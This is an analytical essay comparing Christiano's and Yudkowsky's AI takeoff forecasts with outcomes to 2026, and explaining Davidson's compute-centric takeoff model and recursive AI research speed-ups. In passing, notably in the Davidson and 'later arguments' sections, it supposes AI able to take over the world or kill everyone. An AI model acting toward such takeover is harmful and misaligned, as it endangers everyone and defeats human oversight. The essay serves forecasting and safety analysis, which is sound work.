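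The models failed on problem 6, a combinatorics question, and did not even find the right final answer. Christiano had fixed a rule for choosing the hardest problem. The rule picked problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, the rule picked problem 3 instead. In 2025 it picked problem 6, so the outcome he had given a 4 percent chance did not happen. That outcome had come closer to happening in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve.

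The gold was also partly luck. The research group Epoch AI compared the problems in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. By May 2025, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable, since they had one attempt at each problem and left no logical gaps, but had shown no new kind of ability. If one of the easier problems had been hard, the same models might have missed gold and Yudkowsky might have lost the bet. Christiano had noted in 2022 that an AI would get to try four contests and that one of them might well be easy.

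The result is therefore good evidence that Christiano underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, but weaker evidence for a fast takeoff. DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, and two large, well-funded rivals reached gold in the same month with the kind of model everyone was working on. Christiano expected important advances to arrive in roughly this way. Yudkowsky won because he had put a higher probability on AI reaching gold this soon.

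### Other forecasts from 2021

The most specific of Yudkowsky's general predictions was that AI would take less and less time to go from beginner to better than any human, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. Christiano also expected this to take years in future, rather than the decades it took in chess and Go. AI's progress in mathematics matched this prediction, but because both men made it, the result doesn't favor either of them.

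They differed more about spending. Christiano suggested that a company such as Google might invest $100 billion in training one model. He estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, observers should start to suspect that Christiano was right, and that at $10 trillion the evidence might favour Christiano by a factor of 20. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That is ten times Yudkowsky's $50 billion threshold, but the spending was only planned, and it would pay for running models as well as training them. Nobody is known to have spent $100 billion on training a single model.

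Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that can handle 99 percent of situations, which is almost worthless. Language models have since made a lot of money despite their mistakes, so the comparison was a poor guide to what would sell. He was better at judging which product might matter, since he thought Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, had far more economic potential than the AI Google used to manage its chips. By February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Yudkowsky also guessed that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, and nothing has yet contradicted that.

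In their exchange that November, Yudkowsky asked Christiano about translation and self-driving cars. Christiano's median forecast for 2024 was real-time translation about as good as a skilled bilingual typist, probably with Google in the lead and little revenue for anyone. He described the method as training a big language model and then fine-tuning it on translations. Yudkowsky also thought GPT-3 understood language well enough to put very good translation within reach. General-purpose language models did become good translators, so both were right about the technology. Christiano thought Tesla would probably not achieve full self-driving by 2024, giving it a one-in-three chance, and its cars still needed a supervising driver at the end of that year.

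Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how the models would have to change. Christiano felt that GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and expected larger models, perhaps with a different training objective, to fix this. Yudkowsky expected the fix to require a big architectural innovation. Later systems kept the transformer but added extensive training in step-by-step reasoning. This is closer to what Christiano described, though Yudkowsky had warned that an unforeseen trick might work better than he expected.

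Christiano made his most vulnerable forecast when Yudkowsky pressed him to name things that would not happen before world output doubled in four years. He named prototype factories that could build other factories in under two years, and automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. By late 2026, AI agents could carry out many such experiments from start to finish, while world output was growing at its usual rate. Christiano had allowed that these things could happen at the *beginning* of a four-year doubling, but the doubling would then have to start very soon.

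### The revenue test

Neither Christiano nor his opponents expected AI to have a large effect on total output until fairly late, so in 2023 he proposed looking at the revenue of large, general AI systems, which should give evidence sooner. If takeoff is slow, this revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is fast, revenue will be lower at that point, but nobody had said how much lower. Christiano supposed that a believer in fast takeoff might spread the probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion a year.

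Each tenfold increase in revenue then rules out a sixth of the original fast-takeoff probability. At $1 billion, roughly where Christiano thought revenue would be in 2023, a third is ruled out. Revenue had only a two-thirds chance of getting that far under fast takeoff but was nearly certain to under slow takeoff, so the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two thirds is ruled out and the total factor is 3.

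Christiano thought revenue was on course to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, but it grew much faster than that. Anthropic's revenue alone was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026. An estimate from earlier that year put the revenue of all AI companies at about 0.4 percent of US GDP, which is over $100 billion. By Christiano's reckoning, about two thirds of the range has been used up.

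Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for him. Byrnes didn't think language models were an early form of AGI, so his views on AGI implied nothing about how much language models would earn. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. It would be wrong to treat the law as if it made every possible half-life equally likely, and then to count the measured value as evidence against it. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn $1 billion a year, since the translation industry alone was reportedly worth $60 billion.

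Christiano replied that a belief in fast takeoff does imply that other kinds of AI won't transform the world before AGI arrives, because if they did, the takeoff would be slow. Byrnes could put all his probability on revenue levelling off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and he would not need to change his mind until revenue reached that range. But Christiano asked why $1 trillion would be possible and $10 trillion impossible. He didn't think it had been obvious that deep learning could handle customer support or write useful code.

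Christiano is right that fast takeoff limits how much earlier AI can earn, but Byrnes is also right that the lower end of the range makes the test look stronger than it is, because few people on either side would have been surprised by the first billion. If the range starts at $1 billion, reaching $100 billion covers half of it, and the odds change by a factor of 2.

Rising revenue is evidence against fast takeoff, but no revenue figure can be evidence for it until the takeoff happens. Christiano acknowledged this and thought it unavoidable. Similarly, if one person expects the world to end on a certain date and another expects it to end at some random time before then, each uneventful day favours the first person's prediction.

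The update Christiano announced for the Olympiad, from 30 to 50 percent, changes the odds on a fast takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1. Reaching $100 billion in revenue then changes them to 1:3, or 25 percent. Someone who accepted both updates in full would think a fast takeoff slightly less likely than Christiano did in early 2022.

### World growth up to 2027

World output is still growing at close to its usual rate. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to an October report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Geng and Liu, 2026, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*). War in the Middle East explains some of the weakness. The IMF estimated that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could take 0.9 percentage points off growth in 2026, but adding all of that back would raise the 2026 forecast to only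 4 percent.

AI appears in these figures mainly as investment. The IMF thought the AI boom was offsetting the damage from high oil and gas prices. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) adds that the forecasts assume demand for AI will grow more moderately. The forecasts would be too low if AI began to speed up the whole economy in 2027.

If the forecasts are right, the growth still needed for a four-year doubling is as follows.

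| Four-year period | Growth recorded or forecast (%) | Growth needed in each remaining year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2028 | 3.5, 3.1, 3.4 | 81% |
| 2026–2029 | 3.1, 3.4 | 37% |
| 2027–2030 | 3.4 | 25% |
| 2028–2031 | none | 19% |

With growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, output grows by a factor of 1.066 over the two years. To double over 2026 to 2029, it must then grow by a factor of 2/1.066 = 1.876 in the last two years. Annual growth would have to jump from 3.4 percent in 2027 to 37 percent in 2028 and stay there in 2029.

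So far, Yudkowsky's forecast that output would stay on trend has been correct. Christiano's has not failed, because output has not doubled in a single year. But his view requires some years of very fast growth before very powerful AI arrives, and there is little time left for them if it is only two or three years away. If it is ten years away, present growth rates are almost no evidence about which of them is right.

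### Later arguments about who was closer

In 2021 Christiano described what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. Low growth in the AI industry would be significant evidence, he said, because he expected growth to reach absurd levels quite fast. The industry's growth since then has clearly supported his view. Another sign would be AI that looks very clever but adds little value, and people following the debate were still arguing on internet forums in 2025 and 2026 about whether AI fit that description.

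Some people thought AI's effect on the economy was surprisingly small for systems so capable, and counted this as a win for Yudkowsky. If people on either side had been told in 2021 that an AI would win Olympiad gold and that general-purpose models that good would soon be in wide use, most would have expected to know by then whether a four-year doubling of world output would come before a one-year doubling.

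Others answered that 0.4 percent of US GDP is not small for an industry whose revenue has been tripling every year. At that rate, $100 billion becomes $1 trillion in about two years and $10 trillion in about four. They thought revenue would probably pass $1 trillion before any AI could take over the world. Christiano seems to have expected more than $10 trillion by that point, and Yudkowsky far less than $1 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, their predicted outcome would be closer to Christiano's forecast, but it depends on several more years of growth.

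Another objection was that the comparison is premature. On this view, believers in fast takeoff expected sudden change only once AI could do AI research by itself, so smooth progress before then is at most a mild surprise. Someone who held this view was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail, because AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value. The objection is a fair account of what Yudkowsky expected at the end, but it does less to excuse his doubts about whether incomplete AI could earn much before then.

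They could not agree on whether takeoff had started. Current AI can do things that people once thought only an AGI could do, but it still fails at others that most humans find easy. Some took this to mean that takeoff had begun in a form nobody had predicted. If it has begun, it began before AI had changed the world very much, which is what Christiano meant by a fast takeoff.

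## Davidson's model of takeoff and its successors

Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world before stronger AI arrived, but he gave no equation for how long before. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, tried to calculate this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In the full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, he accepted Christiano's central argument but thought it showed only that progress would be continuous. The slightly worse AI might come a year before the better one, or a second before it. If AI went smoothly from its abilities at the time to AGI in one month, world output might go straight from doubling every 24 years to doubling in one year, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

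### From 20 percent to 100 percent

Davidson measured takeoff by the time AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if organisations that made it a priority could profitably put AI to work on it within a year, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak.

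World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so automating 20 percent of their tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion. Davidson admitted that 20 percent was a fairly arbitrary starting point, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

This scale tracks what AI *could* do, so slow regulators and cautious firms don't distort it as they can distort the four-year doubling test, which depends on what AI has done. No statistical office publishes figures for the scale, and the *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that any attempt to measure it would involve many arbitrary judgement calls.

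### How the loop works

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, starts with the largest training run that anyone has carried out. Its size in effective compute is the product of three things:

effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

The unit is the FLOP, an arithmetic operation, adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. If algorithms become twice as efficient as they were in 2020, each operation counts as two.

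Effective compute then determines how many tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP and that training AI able to do 20 percent of tasks would take 10³². The largest known training run in mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴. He based the AGI figure on *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution. He raised her median tenfold because AGI seemed harder than the kind of AI she was forecasting.

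The gap of four orders of magnitude between 10³² and 10³⁶ is a compromise between conflicting evidence. Among humans, a 10 percent larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, and extrapolating far from that relationship suggests a gap of only one or two orders. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests five orders. The gap would be wider if AI could learn a fifth of all tasks from short exercises but needed exercises lasting months to learn the rest. He thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible.

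As AI takes over tasks, it adds to the work that goes into research. The simplest version of the equation in the *Takeoff speeds report* is

I = L¹⁻ᶠ × Cᶠ

where *I* is the research done in a year, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI performs. Suppose *C* grows a hundredfold. If AI performs 20 percent of the tasks, research grows 2.5-fold. At 50 percent it grows tenfold, and at 80 percent about fortyfold.

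Davidson's simulations use a stricter version, in which the unautomated tasks hold back the rest more. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, total output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. The factor is at most 1/(1 − *x*)³, however much work AI does on its own share. Automating half the tasks thus multiplies output by between two and eight. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses the same kind of equation for hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services.

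In the last step, research improves hardware and software. Each time cumulative research on a technology doubles, its efficiency doubles *r* times. Davidson estimated *r* at about 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Better chips, better algorithms, and more spending from a richer economy make the next training run larger. That run produces an AI that can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats. Davidson also expected a "wake-up" once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks, after which investment would rise sharply and the largest training run would use a fast-growing share of the world's chips.

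The value of *r* for software determines whether progress speeds up when AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of the total research takes twice as much work as the previous one, but the number of AI researchers has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2ʳ. If *r* is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. At 1.25, a doubling that takes a year is followed by one that takes ten months and then one that takes eight and a half. At 0.8, the second takes nearly fourteen months, and progress gradually dies down unless someone supplies more chips. Even at 1.25, progress speeds up more gently than in Christiano's example, where each doubling of AI's capability took half as long as the last.

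Software improves so quickly in these calculations because so many copies of the AGI work on it. Davidson supposed that 20,000 people were doubling the efficiency of algorithms every two years, so that each doubling took 40,000 years of work, and that ideas would be a hundred times harder to find by the time of AGI. The next doubling would then take 4 million years of work. But a company with enough chips to train an AGI with 10³² FLOP could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of those chips, and they would finish in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed about a month.

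### How long takeoff lasts

The following illustration uses invented growth rates. Effective compute has to grow by four orders of magnitude, starting at a rate of one order of magnitude a year. In the last column, AI's help raises the growth rate by 50% with each order of magnitude gained.

| Order of magnitude | Years at a constant rate | Years with growing help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
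| Second | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Total | 4.00 | 2.41 |

Davidson's own rates were lower. Without help from AI, he expected growth of about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders would take eight years. Accounting more carefully for how slowly research and chip production respond to spending raised the estimate to about twelve years, and adding automation cut it to about five.

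He then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff fell to about three years, partly because the simulations included smaller gaps and partly because some of them made AI research easier to automate than other work. Davidson's personal estimates were more spread out. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for practical delays. Both columns below assume that AI can automate everything by 2100.

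| Chance that takeoff is at least this short | Simulations (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

The compute needed for AGI affects these results most, followed by the size of the gap. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. If AGI is close, the gap cannot be very wide. There may also be many chips that nobody has yet used in a large training run. In 2022, the largest run could have grown a thousandfold or more using only existing chips. If the gap is small, a company that bought most of a year's chip production might cross it almost at once.

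The *Takeoff speeds report* concludes from this that doing very large training runs early, while AI is still fairly weak, leaves less room for a sudden jump later. The data-centre boom of the past few years may therefore have made the fastest takeoffs less likely, although it has probably also brought AGI closer.

### What it implies for world output

The simulations also project world output, so they can be checked against Christiano's test. A four-year doubling finished before a one-year doubling began in 74 percent of simulations with the higher compute requirement and 49 percent with the lower one. An eight-year doubling finished before a two-year doubling began in 47 and 32 percent, respectively.

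The result is so close because growth typically speeds up so fast that there is only just time for a four-year doubling. Ten years before full automation, output in the median simulation was doubling every 21 years. The doubling time fell to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go, and 0.7 years with one to go.

These growth rates are probably too high, because firms in the simulations use AI as soon as it is good enough. Davidson expected real firms and regulators to take longer. But AI well beyond human ability might remove these delays or get around them. He thought AI that could kill everyone might arrive before AI had added $10 trillion a year to output. This possibility is Yudkowsky's objection to the test, and it suggests that the 74 percent figure is too favorable to Christiano.

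### Bottlenecks, returns and leaps

Many economists would expect the tasks that AI cannot do to slow everything else down. Davidson's equations allow for this, and they also reserve some tasks for machines and equipment. He guessed that if AI automated all cognitive work, with unlimited AGIs but no extra equipment, output would rise only about sixfold, while hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. He called these wild guesses, but the difference between them matters more than either figure, because the feedback loop depends on faster research and can continue for a while without similar growth in the rest of the economy.

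Software research has its own bottleneck, the computing power researchers need to run experiments. A hundred million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Davidson included this computing power as a separate input, but he had little evidence about how scarce it would become. He was also uneasy about treating the economy as a fixed list of tasks, because automation has always created new ones. He answered that unautomated tasks become more valuable in the simulations, which has a similar effect to adding new tasks.

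The returns to software research are even less certain. The best data came from image recognition, where the efficiency of algorithms had grown by about 52 percent a year while the research going into them, measured by the number of people publishing papers, grew by perhaps 20 percent. That gives an *r* of about 2.5, which Davidson halved because he expected slower progress on AGI than on a convenient benchmark. His simulations used values from 0.8 to 5, which span the threshold above which software can keep accelerating on its own.

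Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. Effective compute treats every new idea as equivalent to more chips, and he expected some ideas to make possible what no number of chips could have done before. Davidson put the chance of a large jump around human level at about 6 percent. He started with an AI Impacts survey that found large jumps in 20 of 38 technological trends, or about half. He divided by four because the researchers had been looking for jumps, and by four again because AGI is so broad and AI's recent progress had been smooth. He then doubled the result to account for the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Each step is a judgement that Yudkowsky could reasonably reject.

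No such leap had occurred by early 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, another Astral Codex Ten essay. The closest was a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began letting models think for longer before answering, and AI started to handle longer tasks sooner than the old trend implied.

### Which inputs held up

The same essay reports a 2025 study by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Davidson and Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing power, so they more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. But they badly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to grow by about 30 percent a year when it grew by about 200 percent.

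They had also ignored the growing length of training runs. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. Without any acceleration, growth of four orders of magnitude would take 7.2 years at the expected rate and 3.9 years at the actual rate.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper on image recognition, and said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, but many remained at the frontier. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The correction also points to a faster takeoff, unless the gap is wider than Davidson thought, which nobody has yet been able to check.

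### Later models

Davidson assumed how fast investment would grow. In Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, investors decide how much to invest by weighing what they could consume today against what more AI would produce later, and expanding too quickly costs them extra. GATE is therefore better for working out how much investment would be worthwhile than for predicting what real investors will do.

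Forethought, a research group that Davidson later joined, studied the software part of the loop by itself. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden modeled what would happen after AI fully automated AI research if only software kept improving. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. Such a jump could end before anyone built a new chip factory, so it might hardly show up in world output until it was over.

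The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best humans at almost all cognitive work. It relies less on comparisons with brains than Davidson's model does, and extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Its forecast for fully automated coding is three to five years later than in the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters now expect AI to help less before that point. If they are right, the early part of Davidson's curve may also be too steep.

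### Signs of the loop in 2026

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up likely came from AI's help with the research. In Davidson's stricter equation, research doubles when AI has automated between 21 and 50 percent of it, depending on how much extra work AI does on its share. Outsiders can do little to check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

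Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This looks like the bottleneck in Davidson's equations, since writing code is only one of the tasks in AI research. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

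The steady index and Kavukcuoglu's remark could both be right. As ideas become harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research to keep progress steady, and AI may have been supplying the extra research. However, the remark is one executive's judgement rather than a measurement like the index.

Davidson expected AI to affect AI research first, and thought it might already have automated 40 percent of tasks there by the time it could automate 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy. METR's estimate for Anthropic, if it is right, fits that order, since world output is still growing at its usual rate. The estimate would fit equally well with a takeoff that ends before output has had time to respond.
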